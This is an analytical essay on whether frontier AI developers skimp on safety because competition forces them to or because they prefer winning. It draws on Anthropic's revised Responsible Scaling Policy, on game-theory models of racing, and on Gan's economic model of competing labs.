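# Why AI developers fall short on safety: competitive pressure or a preference for winning

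## The dispute and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say that powerful AI could do catastrophic harm, but they keep building it fast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a written safety framework in 2025. They found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of it into law. When a developer does less than it said it would, it tends to blame competition, arguing that if it had slowed down, a less careful rival would have taken its place. Critics suspect that the developer fell short simply because it wanted to win.

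Anthropic's own history illustrates the puzzle. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it ties to increasingly capable models, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, citing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "a collective action problem", meaning that one developer's restraint does little good unless the others join in. Futurism quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a member of staff in a personal capacity, points out, though, that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

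People who believe Kaplan see a company trapped by competition, while others see one that found an excuse. Both readings fit what happened, so more argument about the same event won't show which is right.

### Falling short, and two explanations for it

A safety shortfall is a gap between the care a developer takes and the care it has promised or said is needed. Because the standard is the developer's own, readers can identify a shortfall without settling how dangerous AI is. The definition includes what a developer has said is needed because, if only promises counted, a company could close any gap by withdrawing the promise. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, lists the company's own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic expects to meet some of those industry-wide recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.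 If its conduct falls below them, it has a shortfall by its own standard, even without a broken promise.

The constraint explanation is that a developer wants more safety than it provides, but competition makes providing it alone too damaging to the company or useless. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. Even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. She adds that pausing could set a company back further in future. A company that pauses for a month today loses about a month of its lead, but if AI systems were doing all of a rival's research, the rival might get several months' work done in that month.

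The preference explanation is that the developer ranks winning above safety, and would fall short on safety even if something held its rivals back too. The potential rewards are large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Either side can use such figures, as evidence of the pressure on the developer or of the size of the prize. But a company that seeks a valuation only fast progress can justify has at least partly chosen the pressure it faces.

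Unilateral restraint means slowing down or spending on safety while rivals do not. A common rule is a limit that binds every competing developer, by law or by enforceable agreement. According to the constraint explanation, a developer refuses unilateral restraint but would welcome a common rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made roughly this claim, suggesting that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

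### What a choice reveals

Economists have a method for reading wants off conduct. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a theory of consumers could do without their inner satisfactions and work from their purchases. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p when a different basket, y, would have cost no more:

p·x ≥ p·y

A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what an agent chooses among options it could have taken. If a shopper can afford either x or y and buys x, she reveals a preference for x over y. If she is consistent, she will then buy y only when she can't afford x.

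Inferring a preference from a choice depends on the inequality. If y cost more than the shopper had, her buying x doesn't show which she likes better. Similarly, a man who takes the bus every day may love buses or may not own a car. Someone has to find out whether he owns one, because watching him board for another year won't help.

We can see what options a shopper has because the prices are on the shelf. People disagree about which options AI developers have, and much of what looks like a dispute over motives is really about those options. "They chose to race" and "they had no choice" are rival claims about whether developers could have done otherwise. A small worked example shows how much difference this makes.

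### Three developers and the same decision

If two developers must each choose between Careful (holding a model back until the safeguards it needs are ready) and Fast (going ahead without them), there are four possible outcomes. A developer can rank these from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The three developers below rank them differently.

| Outcome, seen by one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Assurance game |
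|---|---|---|---|
| It goes Fast, rival is Careful | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both are Careful | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both go Fast | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| It is Careful, rival goes Fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the standard game theory names for contests in which both players have the same ranking. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would rather they both be careful than both race. In deadlock, each side also does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would rather they both race. In an assurance game, each side prefers to be careful if the other is, and races only if the other races. The constraint explanation covers the dilemma and assurance developers, and the preference explanation covers the deadlock developer.

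If the rival goes Fast, all three developers go Fast too. By going Fast instead of Careful, the dilemma developer gets 2 rather than 1, the deadlock developer 3 rather than 1, and the assurance developer 2 rather than 1. An observer who sees only a developer racing against a racing rival learns that it ranks "both Fast" above "Careful alone", which is true of all three and is not in dispute.

People want to know how the developer ranks "both Careful" against "both Fast". No developer can choose "both Careful" by itself, because that outcome also requires the rival to choose Careful. So we can't identify a developer's motive just from the fact that it races, however often it does so and however eager it seems.

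### Evidence that would tell them apart

A common rule adds the missing option, which is for both sides to be Careful. If everyone races without the rule, a developer deciding whether to back it is choosing between the two outcomes in dispute. The dilemma developer compares 3 with 2 and backs the rule, as does the assurance developer, who compares 4 with 2. The deadlock developer compares 2 with 3 and opposes it. A developer's position on the rule can therefore distinguish dilemma from deadlock, which its racing cannot do.

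The rule has to bind both sides, though. A rule that restrained only the rival would give both the dilemma developer and the deadlock developer their favourite outcome, so support for a rule that exempts the developer doesn't show which type it is. The developer's support also has to affect whether the rule passes. Suppose that backing a rule raises its chance of passing by p, and treat the ranks as amounts, although they are not. The deadlock developer then expects to lose p × (3 − 2), or p. If p is one in a hundred, a little good publicity makes up for the loss. Either type therefore loses little by praising a law that has no prospect of passing, and a developer's position is more revealing when a particular bill might pass.

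Dilemma and assurance developers respond differently to a rival's restraint. If the rival goes Careful, the assurance developer compares 4 for going Careful with 3 for pulling ahead, and goes Careful too. The dilemma developer compares 3 for going Careful with 4 for pulling ahead, and pulls ahead. The deadlock developer also pulls ahead, with 4 for pulling ahead and 2 for going Careful. People who defend a company by saying that it is stuck in a prisoner's dilemma may not notice how unflattering that defense is. Such a company would prefer that everyone slowed down, but it would still take advantage of anyone who slowed down first. "We would be careful if they were" is a stronger claim, and it describes an assurance game.

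Anthropic has made a version of that stronger claim in writing. It says it will match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at a very high level of capability can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Only its conduct in that situation would test the commitment.

Two complications make this test less clean than the one about rules. First, an assurance developer will respond to a rival's restraint only if it believes in that restraint. If we treat the ranks as amounts again and let q be the probability that the rival is Careful, being Careful is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) and going Fast is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so Careful is better only when q is above one half. A developer with good intentions and a low opinion of its competitors will therefore race, and will look just like the others. Second,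 if the game repeats with no known last round, a dilemma developer may hold back now for fear of losing the rival's cooperation later. Suppose one betrayal means that both sides race from then on. Steady cooperation is worth 3 each round, while cheating is worth 4 once and 2 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before it. A dilemma developer can therefore reciprocate out of calculation, at least until it thinks that the next model will decide the race.

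Real developers also have more than two settings, which allows two more tests.

Some safety measures, such as a confidential channel through which staff can report broken safety rules, give rivals almost no advantage. Competition can excuse a developer for omitting a measure only if adopting it would have put the developer at a disadvantage, so a constrained developer should adopt measures like these whatever its rivals do. If it doesn't, that counts against the constraint explanation, though carelessness could also be the reason. Adopting them proves little, because a developer bent on winning could do so without falling behind.

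By contrast, a developer's refusal to make a large sacrifice alone doesn't show which of the three rankings it holds, because all three put "careful alone" last. Making such a sacrifice, however, is evidence about its motives. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that reveals an agent's motives because an agent with other motives would give up too much by doing it. A possible example came late in 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

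What matters here is how much a developer that only wants to win would sacrifice by delaying, which can be a good deal less than it first appears. Part of the work during the delay went into protecting Anthropic's models and technical secrets from thieves, which any competitor would want to do. Restraint can also improve a developer's reputation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once they heard this from the candidates they had lost. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads, and it may well be. It also means that some good behaviour benefits the developer enough to make up for the sacrifice, and an observer has to exclude that part before treating the rest as a signal.

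### Mixed motives and divided companies

Few developers will match one column of the table exactly. A company can want both safety and to win, and which it chooses may depend on what it would have to give up. It might prefer a mild common rule to racing but prefer racing to a strict rule, which would make it a dilemma developer when a mild bill is up for debate and a deadlock developer when a strict one is. Its ranking will also shift with its estimate of the danger. In one essay, Amodei asks for legislation to govern the pace of AI, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" describes a constraint and "undesirable" sounds more like a preference, but one of his reasons for the latter is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is also a concern about rivals. He also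 says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It is useful to ask how much of its lead a developer like this would give up, for how much safety, and under which rule.

A public exchange from the autumn of 2026 shows how one company's mixed record can support opposing views of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* compares a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, with Amodei's list in reply. Calvin's includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the abandoned pause commitment and the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's includes a delayed model, aggressive filtering of biological content and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot to do the things on Amodei's list. He also reports that Amodei concedes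 a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each of them. Adding up the two lists won't settle the matter, because most of the entries are things that more than one of the three developers might do.

A developer's "preference" is shorthand for what emerges from its founders, directors, investors and staff, who may rank the four outcomes differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to people working at AI companies, told Mills that the companies are in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings and internal discussion" about whether to stop and whether they are the good guys. What a company does can depend on who decides. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final judgement on a risk report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on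 the risks that other developers' systems already pose, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve the report.

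## The case that competition compels developers

Anthropic has that rule about trustees because it may one day use the argument the rule covers, which it calls marginal risk analysis. A developer using this argument defends going ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that its rivals' models already pose much the same danger, so its own adds little. Anyone who thinks competition compels developers relies on some version of this argument. Anthropic has set out its version at length because it had to explain why it was taking back a promise.

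### Why a pause might help nobody

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped training to build better safeguards while its competitors carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

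Kaplan put it more bluntly to TIME, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would "most likely lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier". He was describing a case in which Anthropic would not add to the existing risk by continuing. If all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, he said, Anthropic would do as well or better.

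Kaplan claims both that restraint would lose Anthropic its place among the leaders and that it would not improve safety. The first claim could be true without the second. A pause could ruin the company that made it and still leave everyone else somewhat safer, and someone who cared only about safety would then want the company to pause. Kaplan connects the claims by treating Anthropic's place at the frontier as something the public needs. Losing the company's safety research and example would be a public loss if they are very valuable, but if they are not, he is mostly describing a loss to Anthropic.

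Anthropic changed the policy because it thought the situation it feared was likely, though it also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its case therefore depends on a forecast of how rivals would behave during a pause, and outsiders can't check that forecast against anything a rival has done.

### The old promise and the new default

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic's promise to pause depended on fixed capability levels, each with its own required protections. The promise had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help defend against it.

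The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was, including its own contribution, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

So the promise already depended on rivals before 2026, but version 3.0 changed the starting point. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic began with strong protections under the old policy and would lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

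The change in default matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. A company that doesn't know now goes ahead, whereas under the old default it kept its safeguards up. Anthropic warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions about competitors apply, and will have to use its judgement.

The new default doesn't cover everything. Anthropic still promises, whatever others do, to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It moved the more demanding future work into its list of recommendations for the whole industry. That work includes security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model what it is. No existing safeguard got weaker, but the company withdrew promises about safeguards it had not yet built, when its leaders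 thought it might need them within a couple of years.

### What Anthropic says it will do if rivals behave

An appendix to the new policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three situations. In the one described earlier, every relevant competitor can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its models until it can do so.

In another, Anthropic is ahead. If it has built or is about to build what it calls a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. This is what the constraint explanation predicts. "Careful alone" ranked last because the rival pulls ahead, and a company with a long lead can be careful for a while without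 that happening. A developer that simply wanted to win would have less reason to write such a clause, although the clause doesn't restrict the developer until it applies.

In the remaining case, a rival has adopted a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic defines that term very narrowly. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, Anthropic had changed the test. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic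 specified that the second criterion isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Until a model meets the test, neither promise obliges Anthropic to do anything, however well its rivals behave.

A later change is some evidence against the view that competition compels developers. In April 2026 Anthropic added that the appendix doesn't stop it from holding models back in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make them safer. Anthropic called the addition mostly a clarification, and it doesn't promise a pause, but it suggests that the company has that option. If Anthropic can seriously consider stopping alone, then it would lose something to competitors by stopping but isn't forced to continue, and people can reasonably ask how much it would lose.

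If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because rivals' systems are dangerous too, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Reasons that have little to do with rivals

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, and competition is only one of his reasons for it. Another is that the old promise gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered enormously expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund find this persuasive. They add that if Anthropic had kept the promise and later relied on the exception, it would have had a similar incentive to argue that its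 own contribution to the danger was small.

Karnofsky also thinks that some of the protections were unachievable. He says that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security against theft by states. A developer with no rivals could wait, for years if necessary, until somebody could, so competition matters to this argument only because it rules out waiting.

He also objects more generally to binding promises. In Mowshowitz's summary, a company making a commitment years ahead doesn't know enough to choose well, and may have to do something burdensome that does little for safety. Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, holds a similar view. He felt something like grief for the original policy, but had come to think that fixing sharp thresholds and specific safeguards in advance was a bad way for even a responsible developer to set safety policy, because it led people to work on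 the wrong things.

These complaints are about the policy's design, and most would still apply if the company had no rivals. The revision is therefore weaker evidence for the constraint explanation than Kaplan's remarks suggest. The complaints don't show that the company prefers winning either, because a developer could care a great deal about safety, face no competition and still decide that it had written a poor rule. But when a company replaces a rule for several reasons and gives the public mainly the one about competitors, it is hard to tell how much competitors mattered.

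Karnofsky has also said that the industry in 2026 doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma as people usually mean it, in which every company wishes it could be more careful. He thinks some companies, which he chose not to name, are not far behind the leaders and would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals include at least one deadlock developer, and the constraint explanation of Anthropic's conduct depends on the preference explanation being true of another company. That is quite possible, since companies differ and one determined racer can be enough to make the rest race. But every developer can say this about some unnamed competitor, and they can't all be right, because at least one of them must be the competitor that prefers to race.

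### The charge of broken promises

Mowshowitz accepts much of the reasoning but still thinks Anthropic broke its word. He is glad that the company admitted the change before a dangerous model forced it to. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that dropping it made it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic and for developers and governments to coordinate later. He points out that the old exception was for emergencies in which someone else had crossed a line or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to cross it first.

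His evidence is mostly what staff said. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the text. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast. According to Semafor, a board member used the same image in 2026 to describe what the company was giving up.

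Hubinger replies that he said only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they couldn't move. Thomas says that no version of the policy explained what a "commitment" was, but he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, gave the impression of something far more rigid, which he calls poor judgement. He maintains that the company follows whatever its published policy says at the time. He also says that Karnofsky had been consistent about this from the start, and Habryka agrees.

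The reply settles less than it seems to, because a company that can rewrite its policy can follow the current version without ever doing anything it finds burdensome. Mowshowitz therefore wants Anthropic to stop using the word "commit" and say that it "intends" to do things. Thomas answers, roughly, that almost nobody should make unbreakable promises.

The episode is weak evidence about motives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says that the company used the promise to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulating. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment, though he thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier played a bigger one. He disputes the point about regulation, saying the company hoped that voluntary rules would later become law. A developer that only wanted to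 win would have collected benefits like these and dropped the promise before it became a burden, but a developer constrained by competition might also have made the promise hoping that others would follow, and dropped it when they didn't. Eleven other companies did publish similar frameworks, but Thomas describes what they adopted as somewhat limited in substance, so it is unclear how far rivals followed.

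Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have paused under the old policy. He says the policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for breaking them. Williams and Freund hadn't expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. So one can believe both that competition made the promise impossible to keep and that Anthropic shouldn't have made it, since the competition already existed in 2023.

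Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and seriously hurts itself by doing so.

### Fears older than the companies

Some cynics suspect that AI leaders don't believe their own warnings, and talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful or to bring in rules that would shut out smaller competitors. If that were true, there would be little to explain, because the leaders would be neglecting precautions they had never thought necessary.

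The dates of the warnings are evidence against this, because Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave them before they had an AI product to advertise or an AI company to protect. In 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing the danger that a superintelligence might destroy humanity. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped to start OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

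In a 2017 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, when he worked on safety at OpenAI, Dario Amodei worried about an arms race in which developers let safety slide, and hoped that they could be brought to cooperate. He co-founded Anthropic four years later, so the worry was not an excuse he invented for the company.

This is good evidence that the fear is real. It is much weaker evidence of how the leaders rank the outcomes, because a person can fear a technology and still badly want to be the one who builds it. The fear may even strengthen the ambition, if he trusts himself more than anyone else. There is a hint of this in Altman's 2015 essay. He wanted governments to regulate, but in his ideal world "regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Both the dilemma developer and the deadlock developer would back a rule like that, since each expects to be one of the good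 guys. Amodei's hope for cooperation in 2017 is closer to the evidence that would support the constraint explanation, though he expressed it when he had no lead to give up.

### How hard a race pushes

Economists and philosophers have used models to try to work out how strong the competitive pressure is, which is a separate question from whether leaders sincerely feel it. An early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in 2016, showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a team's incentive to be safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much faster three competing labs would develop AI than they would under a common rule.

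He looks at what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research, and its customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize, commercial leadership, and all of them keep something. A lab's payoff is

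S × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where S is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, T is the month in which this lab finishes, r is the monthly rate at which it discounts the future, Π is the prize, p is its chance of winning the prize, and B is what it keeps either way. Finishing early improves p. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, and Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a lab with a year's lead over a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's chance.

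Suppose a lab is considering one more month of delay. Gan uses V for the danger that a month of delay removes, adding up the monthly risks over the whole period. If a common rule delays every lab, all of V counts, no lab's chance of the prize changes, and the only drawback is the wait. The labs should therefore accept any month for which V is greater than r.

A lab delaying alone makes a worse bargain. It has only one of the N labs, so its delay removes only V/N of the danger. It pays r for waiting, and it also loses some of its chance of the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It stops delaying when the two sides are equal:

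V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and π at one half, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, it is 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much danger as the three labs would require under a common rule.

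| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan starts from the first row. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The model adds the contrast with the other rows. The common rule in the last row would nearly halt capability research, and the labs would choose it out of self-interest, since Gan leaves everyone else's losses out of their payoffs.

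The difference in risk between the first row and the last has two causes. The labs compete for a prize, and each lab ignores the share of the danger that falls on the others. If Gan removes the competition first, 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule disappears. If he removes it second, competition accounts for only 39 percent. The share depends on the order because each cause makes the other worse, so he also gives the average, 65 percent. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, but removing only the competition still eliminates 69 percent of the extra risk.

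In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more competitors. With his figures, two labs would each devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability and run a 53 percent risk. Three labs would each devote 50 percent and run a 75 percent risk, and four would devote as much as the model allows. He assumes that the total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

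### One careful lab among racers

Gan's results on unilateral restraint bear on Kaplan's two claims. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent rather than speeding up to take advantage. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

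Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But it still lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points, a very large benefit that is hard to reconcile with the claim that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Most of the reduction occurs because each lab is responsible for a third of the danger, so one that nearly stops removes nearly a third. Even if its rivals didn't react, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 61 percent.

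The model supports the other claim better. The careful lab finishes in month 69 and its rivals in about month 20. Under Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to just over one in a hundred. Its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because the lab is now more likely to survive and benefit from what it keeps. A developer that called this ruin would be valuing leadership more than Gan's labs do.

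Anthropic could fairly object that Gan's model leaves out the company's main worry, which is that the careful lab drops out and the careless ones set the standard. The labs in the model are all equally careful, so it makes no difference which of them drops out. Testing Anthropic's argument would require labs with different safety records, and some idea of how much a careful lab improves the behaviour of the others by staying in.

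The labs in Gan's model also never run short of money. Their computing power doubles every six months however slowly they develop their AI, and they earn nothing from customers. Real companies can buy more chips only if they keep investors and customers happy, and Rodriguez's argument about holding back depends on this constraint. Gan's model therefore probably understates the pressure in this respect.

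More spending on safety wouldn't relieve the competitive pressure. In Gan's model, when every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs respond by racing faster, putting all their remaining computing power into capability. Risk still falls, to about 54 percent, but it would be 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan draws the same lesson about the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed to controls and audits but not to a limit on speed, so each still gains as much as before from going faster.

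### When danger should slow the racers down

Leaders who call AI extremely dangerous and also say they can't slow down are making a stronger claim about competition than they may realise, because the labs in these models fear catastrophe too. The more danger a month of delay would remove, the bigger the prize for winning must be for a lab to refuse that delay. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a racing lab turns down months of delay that would remove up to 1.7 percent. To get the same behaviour at 75 percent, he has to assume a lab that turns down 8.3 percent. By the same arithmetic, a year's lead over a rival has to multiply a lab's odds of winning by about 1.1 when the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, and by 2.5 when it is 75 percent.

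Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a related result, in a 2026 paper that Gan summarises, for two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. Racing indefinitely can be an equilibrium if the risk is low, but if it is high, at least one firm would do better by changing course. A developer that believes the risk is high therefore can't just appeal to "the race". It also has to explain why its rivals, who face the same disaster, would keep going. They might think the risk is low or doubt that anyone else will slow down.

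Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, harder to sustain. This may be because a developer in the assurance game slows down only if it thinks its rival probably will too. If it can't see what the rival has built, it can't tell whether the rival is slowing down or racing in private, and it may race as a precaution. This adds weight to Anthropic's warning about missing information, because secrecy makes it hard to observe the condition that would trigger Anthropic's promise to match its rivals. But secrecy is partly the developers' own choice. A company that wanted its rivals to trust it could let them see more, as Anthropic says it intends to do.

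### What the numbers depend on

Gan acknowledges that he had no measurement of how strongly the market rewards finishing early. He instead calculated how strong the reward would have to be for three labs to spend half their computing power on capability, and used that figure. His model therefore shows how strong competition would need to be if labs race at that speed for these reasons, but it can't show that competition is strong. If the reward were half as strong, the labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability, take about 29 months and run a 49 percent risk.

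For some starting values, no reward produces the race Gan assumed. This happens if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan thinks his figure should be higher than theirs because he assumes that AI reaches takeoff at full speed, but the result depends heavily on a number nobody knows. The labs don't become careful in these cases. If he keeps the reward at its original strength and shortens the takeoff period, they race faster.

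Gan's most important assumption is that a lab gains nothing from racing as such. In his payoff formula, it wants to survive, to finish soon and to win the prize. Under a common rule, it has the same one-in-three chance of the prize as in the race, and a far better chance of surviving to collect it. With his figures, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule. Each lab would gain by cheating if the others slowed down, but all of them would vote for a rule that bound everyone. Gan has in effect assumed that the labs are dilemma developers, and shown how fast such developers would race. A real company that turned down an enforceable rule like his would have to disagree with him about the danger or the rule's effects, or want something that he left out of the formula.

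## The case that developers would rather win

Critics of the developers think they know what Gan left out. They say that the companies want to win more than they want to be safe, and that their conduct proves it. The argument has four premises:

1. If an agent keeps choosing one thing when it could have had another, it ranks the thing it chose higher.
2. Developers had alternatives. They could have stayed out of the race, kept behind the frontier, raised less money, or given safety work the resources they had promised it.
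3. They chose speed each time.
4. The reasons they gave changed, but the choice didn't.

If all four premises are true, developers rank winning above safety. The last premise is needed because a single choice with a single reason is easy to excuse. If a man says he is working late to meet a deadline, then gives a new reason for working late after the deadline passes, he probably prefers being at the office to being at home.

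Critics mostly cite OpenAI's conduct. They also cite Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause, but the case against the industry as a whole is weaker than the case against OpenAI.

### Money, glory and control

Critics differ on what they think developers want to win. The simplest accusation is that developers are ordinary profit-seeking firms. Only giant technology companies and the largest investors can pay for a frontier model, and they are unlikely to fund a company that might refuse to sell the result. OpenAI's nonprofit board learned this in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and he returned to the job within days.

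That is a good reason to expect developers to chase money, whoever runs them. But it makes their conduct weaker evidence of what their leaders want, because even a leader who cared only about safety would have to chase money or lose funding.

Other people see the rivalry as a personal contest. According to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, Altman learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told his staff to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. By 2026 the two companies were racing to sell shares to the public first, partly because each wanted to establish its own chief executive as the leading voice of AI. The head of a company that ranks AI models called it "all-out war between these guys". Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry. Competitive pressure could also explain the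 ChatGPT release, since OpenAI was worried about a rival's product. But Anthropic hadn't released that product, and a company that rushes to release first adds to the pressure it complains about.

Some leaders may mainly want control over how AI turns out, and think they can have it only by building AI themselves. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Kaplan defends Anthropic's place at the frontier on similar grounds. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the natural next step in evolution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) rejects the charge of seeking power. He says that OpenAI will resist letting a few companies hold power, and wants to make AI available to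 as many people as possible.

Krueger thinks several motives drive the race. He also named the desire to make "tons of money" and the belief that somebody else will build AI anyway. He thinks the chief executives are frightened of what they are building and desperate for something to defuse the race, but wrongly believe that nothing can. This last point fits the explanation that competitive pressure constrains developers.

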